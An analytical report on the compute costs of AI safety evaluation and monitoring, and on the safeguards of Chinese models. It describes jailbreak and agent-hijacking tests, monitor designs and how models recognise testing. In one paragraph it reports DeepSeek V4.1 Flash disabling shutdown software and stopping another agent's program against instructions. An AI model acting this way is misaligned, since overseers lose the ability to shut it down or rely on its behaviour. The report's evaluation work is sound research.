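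General benchmarks for agents cost similar amounts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counted 242 full runs on the same leaderboard after it had grown, which cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 a run. Costs varied widely. A run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829 depending on the model and the software around it.

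Some tests of whether a model can do AI research are more expensive because the agent has to train models. Attempting all seven tasks in RE-Bench, from the American non-profit METR, once takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours in total. PaperBench asks agents to reproduce 20 research papers, and testing one agent costs about $9,500. Repeating the whole leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues eight times to get reliable results would cost around $320,000, or about $36,000 for each model. The cost per model is equivalent to 18,000 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of the compute for V3's final training run.

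### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform at its best during testing. It includes giving the model better tools, more tokens and more chances to correct its answer. Without enough of it, a test may end too early, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model can't do something dangerous.

AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the token limit doubles. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens would cut the maximum token use by four-fifths and miss about 12 of those 25 points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, so a developer short of compute could run a less thorough test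 and still catch most of what the full one would.

How much the extra tokens matter depends on the subject. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, scores rose by about 12 points. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Question-and-answer tests about dangerous biology may be more like HealthBench and so need little compute, but McFadyen and colleagues did not test this.

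Spending more doesn't reliably produce better results either. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on a web-browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another got 42% for $171. A team that knows how to set up an agent can save a lot of compute, so know-how partly substitutes for chips in this work.

A developer that tests three sets of tools on four versions of its model, each with and without refusal training, would run the 71 hacking tasks 24 times. At five attempts per task each time, that is 8,520 attempts, which would use 42,600 GPU-hours and cost about $85,000. This is 21 hours on V3's cluster, or 1.5% of the compute for its final training run. For a run as large as the earlier Kimi K3 example, the share would be 0.1%.

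The compute needed for testing is growing. AISI researchers compared 289 tasks and found that a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*. Taken literally, these figures mean that doubling the length of a task more than triples the tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a test suite that kept up would need about 20 times as many tokens after a year. This estimate is very rough, and falling token prices would offset some of the increase in cost.

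Even so, the totals would stay manageable for a while. Fifty week-long tasks with five attempts each, at a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $50,000 to $300,000 at AISI's implied prices. That is 0.9% to 5.4% of the cost of V3's final run, but at most 0.35% of the cost in the Kimi K3 example. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that saves steps and tokens by predicting how an attempt will end and stopping it early, while preserving the ranking of agents.

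### What outside testers spend

Few companies publish what they spend on testing, so the budgets of independent testers are the nearest guide. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the annual budgets of two non-profit testers, METR and Apollo Research, at about $5 million and $15 million respectively.

Compute is becoming a problem even for people who test American models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and that larger tests were becoming too expensive. Testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily and testers having to stay on good terms with them. If he is right,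 a national shortage of compute can't explain why testers are short of time and access even at developers with far more chips than any Chinese company.

Other testing costs can be much larger than the cost of compute. The testing company EquiStamp has been asked to build a harder hacking test that uses serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about a single flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. At AISI's average price, 355 attempts at existing tasks cost $3,550. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models have also begun to recognise when someone is testing them, which makes results harder to trust. Dealing with that takes researchers' time as well as compute.

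### A $25 million programme on a smaller budget

An Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that a large company would spend $25 million to do the work of METR and Apollo, a figure that allows for companies' higher salaries. It projects that OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add a thousandth or less. The essay is about whether safety laws would slow American companies, but the same calculation shows that a fixed cost would take a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. The table also includes a $5 million programme, the size of METR's estimated budget.

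| Training budget | $25 million programme | $5 million programme |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion (low estimate for GPT-6) | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| $2.5 billion (ten times smaller) | 1% | 0.2% |
| $250 million (a hundred times smaller) | 10% | 2% |
| $86 million (Kimi K3 example, at $2 per GPU-hour) | 29% | 6% |
| $5.6 million (DeepSeek-V3's final run) | 448% | 90% |

A $25 million safety programme could take a tenth of the budget of a developer with $250 million, but only a negligible share of the budget of an American laboratory a hundred times larger. This gap is weak support for the compute-scarcity explanation, because very little of the money would buy compute. The 24 rounds of hacking tests would cost $85,000, about 0.3% of the $25 million. Even if tests in biology, AI research and other areas brought the compute bill to $2.5 million, that would be only 1% of the smaller developer's budget.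 Most of the rest of the programme's budget would go to salaries, which export controls don't limit. The table is therefore better evidence that the smaller Chinese developers have little money than that they lack chips.

The percentages depend on several assumptions, including the cost of staff. If 80% of the $25 million went on salaries and a Chinese company paid its staff half as much, the programme would cost $15 million, or 6% of a $250 million budget. But people who can write and judge a test on pathogens are scarce, and a company that had to compete for them might save much less.

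A developer can also use tests that other people have written. AISI offers a free toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it announced that it was publishing more of its evaluation software. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of realistic hacking tests, has been run on models from Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. But public tests are less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues found agents looking up the answers to a benchmark online instead of doing the task, so a developer would still want some private tests.

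Smaller and cheaper models reduce the compute bill much further but hardly affect salaries. *CFAgentBench* priced the same set of tests at $0.78 to $2.98 on models with published weights and at roughly $12 to $57 on Anthropic's Claude models. *TraceBench* lists a million output tokens at $1.20 for MiniMax's M2.7 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Prices don't measure compute exactly, since companies choose their own margins, but margins are unlikely to explain all of a 25-fold difference.

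The comparison also depends on how many models a developer releases, because METR's and Apollo's budgets cover a year, whereas the training cost is for one model. A developer that releases four models a year could spread the same staff and tests over all of them, and the cost per release would fall to about a quarter, plus the compute for each new round of testing.

The essay leaves most of the indirect cost out of its $25 million figure. People at AI companies told its author that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, ten times his figure. A smaller budget doesn't make the delay shorter. Two weeks of testing is 8% of the six months between Moonshot's major releases, and extra chips would shorten only the time spent running computations.

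The big internet companies could cover the cost more easily. For Alibaba, $25 million is 0.3% of one quarter's capital spending, so it could pay for the whole programme.

### Monitoring a model in service

The compute that a monitor adds to serving a model depends mainly on the monitor's size relative to that model and on how much of the traffic it reads.

Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs, increased compute use by 23.7%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then replaced them with a single classifier that reads both sides of a conversation. It halved the number of successful attempts in human testing but used 50% more compute.

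The design Anthropic eventually adopted adds about 1% to compute use. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal signals, screens all traffic. Because the model has already computed these signals to write its answer, the probe needs almost no extra compute. Only the exchanges it flags go to a larger classifier. Over a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, 87% fewer than the first version.

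A separate Anthropic study found that screening its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with the smaller 3.5 Haiku raised inference costs by about 25%. Its best method of reusing the main model's own computation added only as much compute as one extra layer, perhaps 1% or 2% for a large model with dozens of layers. Google researchers describe probes of this type for their own models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In preliminary experiments, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes did better than separate language models with many more parameters.

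OpenAI's monitoring has at times used a larger share of compute. Small, fast classifiers flag text on sensitive subjects such as biology, and a reasoning model then judges that text against OpenAI's policies. In some launches this safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and more compute, then adjusts as it learns about the risks, so the 16% is a peak.

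A Chinese developer could not assume that it would reach 1% overhead straight away. Anthropic needed several designs and 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, about a year's work for one person, and it measured the 1% on Claude Opus 4, a large model. Chinese developers often build models that activate only a few of their parameters at a time. These models take less compute to serve, so a separate monitor adds a larger percentage. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, according to its technical report. A guard model with 8 billion, like the largest Qwen3Guard, could add up to about 22% to the arithmetic per token, and one with 1.7 billion, like Sangfor's, about 5%. The real overhead would be lower, because a guard model mainly reads existing text, which chips do much faster than writing new text.

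### Monitors and paying customers use the same chips

The developer in the earlier example has 50,000 H100-equivalents and uses 85% of them, or 42,500, for inference. If it can't get more chips, it has to run the monitor on some of those 42,500.

| Monitor | Overhead | Chips it would take | GPU-hours in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 23.7% on top of serving | 8,140 | 71 million |
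| OpenAI's safety reasoning at its peak | 16% of the total | 6,800 | 60 million, if it never fell |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | About 1% on top of serving | 420 | 3.7 million |

Even the monitor that needs the least compute would use more in a year than V3's final training run, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours. In a little over four days, that monitor would use as much compute as the 24 rounds of hacking tests. With the monitor that needs the most compute, the developer could serve only about 81% as many users as before.

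The compute-scarcity explanation is therefore strongest for monitoring. Chinese developers have been shortest of inference chips, and several turned away paying customers in early 2026. A company that had just cut subscriptions would have to cut them further to run a monitor, and its managers would see the lost revenue immediately. Monitoring and customer demand also both need the most compute around launches. OpenAI's use of compute for safety reasoning was highest then, and Moonshot's users found Kimi K2 too slow when it launched.

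The pressure is probably weaker than this suggests. A developer doesn't have to monitor everything with a large model. It can screen messages with a check that uses little compute and examine only the suspicious ones, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do. A guard model with a few billion parameters doesn't need the best hardware. Because it mostly reads text, it could probably run on Huawei chips or on the gaming cards that Chinese companies have bought in large numbers. Those chips have other uses, but they are much easier to get than Nvidia's best.

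A developer that already runs a guard model to catch politically sensitive content would need little extra compute to have it flag questions about weapons as well. Most of the extra cost would be for training data and for staff to handle what the model flags. If a company monitors for only one of these, that is more likely due to what regulators ask for than to a lack of chips.

Compute scarcity could explain why a developer used a small monitor instead of a large one, or checked only some of its traffic. It is a poor explanation for having no monitor at all when the overhead is only 1% to 5%. The developer might instead lack the know-how to build a monitor that efficient, although Anthropic and Google have described the main ideas publicly.

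### Models with published weights

When another company downloads a model's published weights and serves the model on its own chips, the original developer pays for neither the answers nor the monitoring. If 70% of a model's use took place on other companies' machines, the developer's monitoring bill would be 30% of what it would have been had it served everyone itself. The developer can't see or block use on those machines, however many chips it has, and it can't withdraw the copies. The costs in the table above still apply to its own chatbot and paid service.

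Publishing weights also makes testing before release more important, since the developer can't rely on a monitor to catch what refusal training misses. It may need to test what the model can do after someone has retrained it to stop refusing, which means repeating the rounds of attempts on another version. By the earlier figures, one more round of the 71 hacking tasks with a single set of tools would cost about $3,550.

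The companies that host copies of an open-weight model could run monitors themselves. OpenAI has published the weights of two safety classifiers, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which anyone may use and modify for free. Hosts have the main model's weights and can read its internal signals, so the original developer could train a probe on those signals and publish it with the model, using almost no compute. But nobody can make the hosts use it. A host that ran a larger classifier would have to pay for the extra inference, while competitors offering the same model without one could charge less.

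## Which safeguards Chinese models have and lack

The safeguards on Chinese models are uneven. In tests in 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to build software attacks when testers ran it as an agent. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also tried to build such attacks. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Chinese developers publish few safety results, yet thousands of Chinese AI services have gone through the government's checks on political and illegal content. Any explanation based on scarce compute has to account for why developers short of chips have done some kinds of safety work and neglected others.

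### Few published results

The consultancy SemiAnalysis looked for safety results on 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It searched release notes, technical reports and model cards (the short documents that accompany a model). It found results for 31 models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results published by the day of release, according to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site relaying a Reuters report. To count, a result had to be a number or a substantive finding about that particular model, for instance on harmful answers, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model was not enough.

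The 3.6% figure probably overstates the shortfall. SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's test result toward its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its largest model and also released seven smaller ones would score one in eight. SemiAnalysis also warned that the lack of a published test does not mean nobody ran one. Measuring the gap with American developers would require counting their releases in the same way.

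DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document about its training methods that it evaluates safety, tests its models with simulated attacks and has internal systems for managing risk, but these statements don't include results for a specific model. The first preprint of its R1 paper, from January 2025, had no safety test results either. The version that *Nature* published that September, after peer review, compared R1's safety with that of other companies' models. DeepSeek rated R1 as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and safer when an external filter was running. Washington halted sales of the H20 chip for three months between the two versions, so a better supply of chips can't explain the addition. DeepSeek more likely added the results to satisfy reviewers.

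Zhipu published coding scores for GLM-5.2, but the American government's testers noted that it published no results on the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or refusals. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, Zhipu has said publicly that it uses NetEase, a Chinese internet company, to assess dangerous capabilities before release. Either Zhipu had GLM-5.2 tested and kept the results private, or it did not use the service for this model. Alibaba put a good deal of work into its Qwen3Guard classifiers, which anyone can run alongside a Qwen model, but they are little evidence of how the Qwen models themselves will behave.

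Some signs point to more safety work during 2026, the year the shortage became severe. In September, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI risk research organisation Concordia AI, covered Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3. In October it covered a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's measures against reward hacking by agents, and curbs on cyber offence in Kimi. If scarcity simply displaced safety work, we would expect these companies to have been cutting back by then. They may still have done less than they would have with more chips.

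### American and British tests

The most detailed outside tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body of the US Commerce Department. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated about three weeks after Zhipu released the model in June. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its safety tests covered jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals, and agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them.

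| What CAISI tested | Sample | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for hacking help with a stated malicious purpose | 30 requests, on their own and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| Building software attacks as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese models |
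| Hijacking by known attacks | 4 malicious goals, each by email, calendar entry and document; best of 31 attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking by attacks tailored to the model | 1 goal and 1 route, 5 runs of an automated search | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed American ones |

The American models had an advantage in the biology test. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, with no monitor screening requests or answers. It tested the public versions of the American models, including any classifiers their developers had set up for biology. The gap therefore reflects monitoring as well as safety training. The test does measure what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 would get. CAISI described even that as a lower bound on misuse, because people with the weights can remove a model's refusals altogether.

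GLM-5.2 also did better than DeepSeek's models, and that comparison is more even because CAISI ran those models from their weights too. This is some evidence against the compute-scarcity explanation. Four months before GLM-5.2's release, Zhipu was cutting subscriptions and appealing for GPUs, yet the model was harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested.

A shortage of compute could help explain why GLM-5.2 builds attacks when it works as an agent, since safety training for agents takes so many tokens. But the requests also differed. The 30 that GLM-5.2 mostly refused were openly malicious, whereas an agent working on a software flaw looks much like a security engineer doing the same job. Some customers want that help. Kristy Loke recounts in Graylin and colleagues that Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, turned to GLM-5.2 for its defence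 against an intrusion in July 2026 after an American model had refused. Even with plenty of chips, a developer that wants to sell a strong coding model may not want it to refuse this kind of work.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and before it published the weights. On 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

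The two institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used on Anthropic's model. K3 completed the whole attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. The network had no defenders, so the result overstates what K3 could do to a well-protected company. The institutes reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of their tests. Because of the way K3 was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests, and they did not publish a refusal rate.

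These gaps matter more as the models improve. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the institute's narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. At that lag, an ability that American developers release behind classifiers becomes available within months in a form that nobody monitors.

CAISI's earlier results for DeepSeek were worse. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and the American models complied with 8%, according to NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow planted instructions, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* adds. GLM-5.2's better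 showing nine months later came from a different company and different tests, so it isn't proof of a national trend, but it does show that a Chinese developer could do much better in a year when chips were short. (The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades companies' overall safety practices, still gave DeepSeek an F in 2026, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported.)

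CAISI has a stake in how these results look because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that American AI dominated "adversary AI". The test designs are public enough for others to check much of the work, and the British institute's part in the Kimi test makes that one harder to dismiss as politics. Coverage is a bigger problem, because a few models that alarmed Washington are not a fair sample of 857 releases. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that American testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic". The official recalled that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the department for months.

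### Chinese tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, launched China's best-known public benchmark in April 2024. In July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu on the safety of their coding abilities, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Nine of the 15 were Alibaba's Qwen models, so the ratings describe Alibaba's range better than DeepSeek's or Zhipu's.

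CAICT usually withholds the names of the models it tests, which limits the pressure its results can put on any one company. A November 2025 CAICT report said that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose 200% when testers tried to induce such output. A joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive subjects. Monitoring for such content takes more compute, because the monitor has to process the reasoning as well as the answer, and the reasoning is often much longer.

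CAICT's published benchmark results narrowed in 2025 to false statements and the security of coding models, as AI Safety in China noted. In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, its largest revision so far, which added deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields, the safety of agents, and risks in industries such as energy and finance. The first results under the new version covered agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

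CAICT hasn't yet tested most of what it added. The categories it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark, and it has not made clear when it will test the rest. Companies must register to take part, so a developer that wants to hide problems with its models could avoid the tests by not registering. CAICT tests the registered companies' models in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes results.

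Concordia AI's separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores models on their dangerous abilities and their safeguards, and combines the two in a risk index. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise means that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It isn't evidence that developers had cut safety work, because the index also rises when models become more capable and their safeguards stay the same.

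A smaller Beijing group, Fangcun AI, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. In 34 evaluations of the model as an agent, it did better than earlier V4 models on several tests, including scenarios that invited blackmail. But when testers warned the agent that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2%. In one long task, the agent stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

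Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Fangcun's method is as relevant to the compute-scarcity explanation as its findings. It used DeepSeek's ordinary public service and received no money, free compute or special access from the company. DeepSeek could presumably have run the same tests before release for the cost of the inference.

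### The compulsory tests

Chinese developers do carry out one large body of testing without fail. Any company that offers the public a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. ChinaTalk describes three main requirements:

- a safety assessment report, often more than 100 pages long, on the sources of the training data and the security measures
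- a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords covering 31 categories of risk, among them political sensitivity, violence and discrimination
- a question bank, which the Wall Street Journal put at 20,000 to 70,000 questions, to check that the model answers properly, refuses what it should, and does not refuse ordinary questions

There have been more than 6,000 filings. Alibaba has 67 registered products and algorithms, and DeepSeek has three. DeepSeek has released many more than three models, so a single filing apparently covers more than one version.

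A small industry helps companies prepare their filings. A ChinaTalk writer posing as a student start-up got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan ($2,000 to $11,000) from vendors on Taobao, a shopping site. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days. The regulator then takes two to five months to review a filing, and a rejected applicant may lose a year. The process is a far greater burden for a start-up than for Alibaba, though some cities subsidize companies that have registered.

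The wait burdens developers more than the computing does. At the rates used earlier, answering 70,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each takes about 85 GPU-hours, or 170 if a second model judges the answers. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 could do both in five minutes. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost $340, less than a fifth of the lowest quote for help with the paperwork. Running and judging all the questions on 100 unfinished versions of a model would take 17,000 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of V3's final training run. Checking text against a keyword list takes almost no compute.

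### Comparing compulsory and voluntary work

So companies find the compute for what the law requires, even when they ration it elsewhere. This doesn't show that they would also test for weapons risks if required to, because the compulsory tests take so little compute that even a company desperate for chips would run them. The comparison alone can't show whether companies skip voluntary tests because nobody demands them or because they take more compute.

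Running 10,000 questions about dangerous biology takes about 24 GPU-hours with a judge model, the same compute as a test of that size from the regulator's question bank, which works the same way. If a company runs the compulsory bank but skips the biology questions, compute isn't the reason. The company might lack know-how, since the government sets the 31 categories and vendors know what the reviewers look for, while good biology questions need specialists to write them. Weak incentives might also be the reason. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese regulators have concentrated on political and social content, and that poor results from leading companies on tests of weapons risks have brought little response.

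Agent tests are different because either explanation could account for a developer skipping them. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks five times each takes about 1,775 GPU-hours, roughly ten times as much as the compulsory bank, and no rule requires it. That is still a small amount of compute for any of the companies named here.

DeepSeek offers the clearest contrast between political training and safety training within one company. In CAISI's evaluation, its models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. The same chip shortage applied to both kinds of training. The contrast is suggestive at best, because part of the political slant may come from Chinese training data rather than deliberate effort.

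Monitoring would be a better test, because it uses compute for as long as a model is in service. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a two-stage filter on the company's own service. Keyword matching flags exchanges that might be risky, and a DeepSeek model then reviews them using a written prompt. This resembles the low-compute designs that Anthropic and OpenAI arrived at, and it shows that a Chinese developer had enough compute to monitor its own service even in 2025. DeepSeek could add hacking or biological weapons to the prompt without training a new model, so a lack of chips would be a weak justification if the filter missed those subjects.

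Compulsory rules may also crowd out other safety work. A team that has spent months on a filing may feel its safety work is done, and a company can point to its registration when customers ask about safety. This is hard to prove, but it fits Graylin's finding that developers treat safety as a matter of compliance.

### China's public testers

China has no single counterpart to CAISI or AISI. Its government is building a network of institutions with different jobs, as Paul Triolo describes in Graylin and colleagues. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the technology for testing, while Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work more on defining risks and setting standards. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the main job of the China AI Safety and Development Association,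 launched in February 2025, was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear set up to test models itself.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to test the most capable models because it trains its own large models. Testers have to run models at scale, examine unfinished versions and notice when a model has already seen the test questions in training. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a scheme that tests abilities, safety, agent behaviour and tool use together throughout a model's development. But the laboratory also competes with the companies it might test. Triolo points out that it is a developer, a state-supported research institute and a commercial operation, and a rival would have good reason to hesitate before giving it an unreleased model.

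China's public testers can run models with published weights on their own chips, and would need only a few chips to do so. The 512 A800 accelerators that Shanghai AI Laboratory used for safety training could run AISI's 71 hacking tasks, at five attempts each, in about three and a half hours. A lack of compute therefore probably doesn't explain CAICT's delay in testing the new parts of its benchmark. Writing the tests, finding specialists and persuading companies to take part are more likely obstacles.

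According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, Chinese regulation of the most advanced AI does not require regular adversarial testing and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

That could change. TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI safety standards, set up a dedicated working group in March 2026, with Zhou as chair and vice-chairs from the police ministry's research arm, the national cybersecurity agencies and CAICT. At its first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The group's early priorities include agent safety and guardrails. In September the committee published a new version of its governance framework, warning that models might gain access to outside resources without permission, deceive evaluators or hide their abilities.

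A framework does not require companies to test for any of this. If the regulator added agent tests to the registration requirements, Chinese developers would for the first time have to run safety tests that take more than a trivial amount of compute. They might comply promptly or ask for exemptions because they lacked chips, and either response would be much better evidence about the compute-scarcity explanation than the question banks are.

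## Whether more chips would bring more safety work

There is no public record of a Chinese developer that gained a large number of chips and then did more safety work, or less. The last step of the compute-scarcity explanation, that more chips would bring more safety work, therefore depends on reasoning about how a company divides its compute. In a simple economic model, the result depends mainly on how much the company already valued safety.

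### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has C units of compute and uses K of them for capability and S for safety. Its managers try to make

a ln K + b ln(S + m)

as large as possible, where K + S = C. The weights a and b measure how much they care about capability and safety. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. The number m stands for the safety that managers think they get without using any compute, for instance from old training data or from tests that outsiders run.

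An extra unit of compute is worth a/K in capability work and b/(S + m) in safety work. If one value is higher, the developer gains by moving compute to that use until the two values are equal.

A developer with a = 90, b = 10 and m = 0 splits 100 units of compute into 90 for capability and 10 for safety, and an extra unit is worth 1 in either use. If export controls cut its compute to 50 units, the split becomes 45 and 5, and an extra unit is worth 2. A safety task must then be twice as valuable to justify the same amount of compute. Safety compute has halved, but it's still 10% of the budget. Other values of a, b and m give very different results.

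| Weights | Safety compute with 50 units | With 100 units | With 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 90, b = 10, m = 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| a = 90, b = 10, m = 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| a = 99, b = 1, m = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When m is 5, halving the budget cuts safety compute by 91%. The managers think the model is already partly safe, so they readily give up the first units of safety work, while they still badly want compute for capability. The compute-scarcity explanation depends on developers like this, whose safety work shrinks much faster than their budget. More chips would greatly increase their safety work, since doubling the budget from 100 units nearly triples safety compute.

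A developer with weights of 99 and 1 does no safety work at any of these sizes, and would not start until it had 495 units. If it had m = 0 instead, it would put one unit in every hundred into safety. Extra chips add almost no safety work in either case. An outsider who looked only at the 50-unit column would struggle to tell 0.5 from 0, even though one developer would put 1% of any new chips into safety and the other would put in none until it reached 495 units.

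A developer can't always run half a test, so a compute shortage can affect testing differently from training. Suppose a dangerous-capability evaluation takes 2 units of compute, and the developer uses everything else for capability with a = 90. Running the evaluation lowers the value of its capability work by 90 × ln(100/98), or 1.8, when it has 100 units, and by 90 × ln(50/48), or 3.7, when it has 50. If managers value the evaluation at 3, they run it with 100 units and skip it with 50.

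That is why a shortage most affects work that needs a fixed amount of compute. But halving a company's compute only roughly doubles what it gives up to run a test, so it changes the decision only if the company had valued the test at between one and two times what it gave up before. The hacking tests discussed earlier took between 0.1% and 1.5% of the compute for a training run. A company that dropped them because its compute had halved must have placed very little value on them before.

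Real developers also have customers to serve. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a leading laboratory that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety research, and asks which of the two larger shares it should cut to do more safety research. If the laboratory can later use its research chips to serve customers, it loses less by cutting the compute that serves customers until capability research takes about 64% of the total. A Chinese developer that uses 85% of its chips to serve users has at most 15% in capability research, far below that level. On Gan's reasoning, it should take extra safety compute from the chips that serve users, which would reduce sales and be hard for a start-up that already loses money. Gan's figures describe an imagined 18-month run-up to AI that outperforms the best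 human experts, so they are only a rough guide to a Chinese company today.

### What competitors change

A company that cares about safety may still neglect it if a rival is close behind. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety while competing for a single prize. A developer that uses X_p units for performance and X_s for safety gets

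p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ),

where s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. The exponents α and β say how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ says how much harder a stronger model is to make safe.

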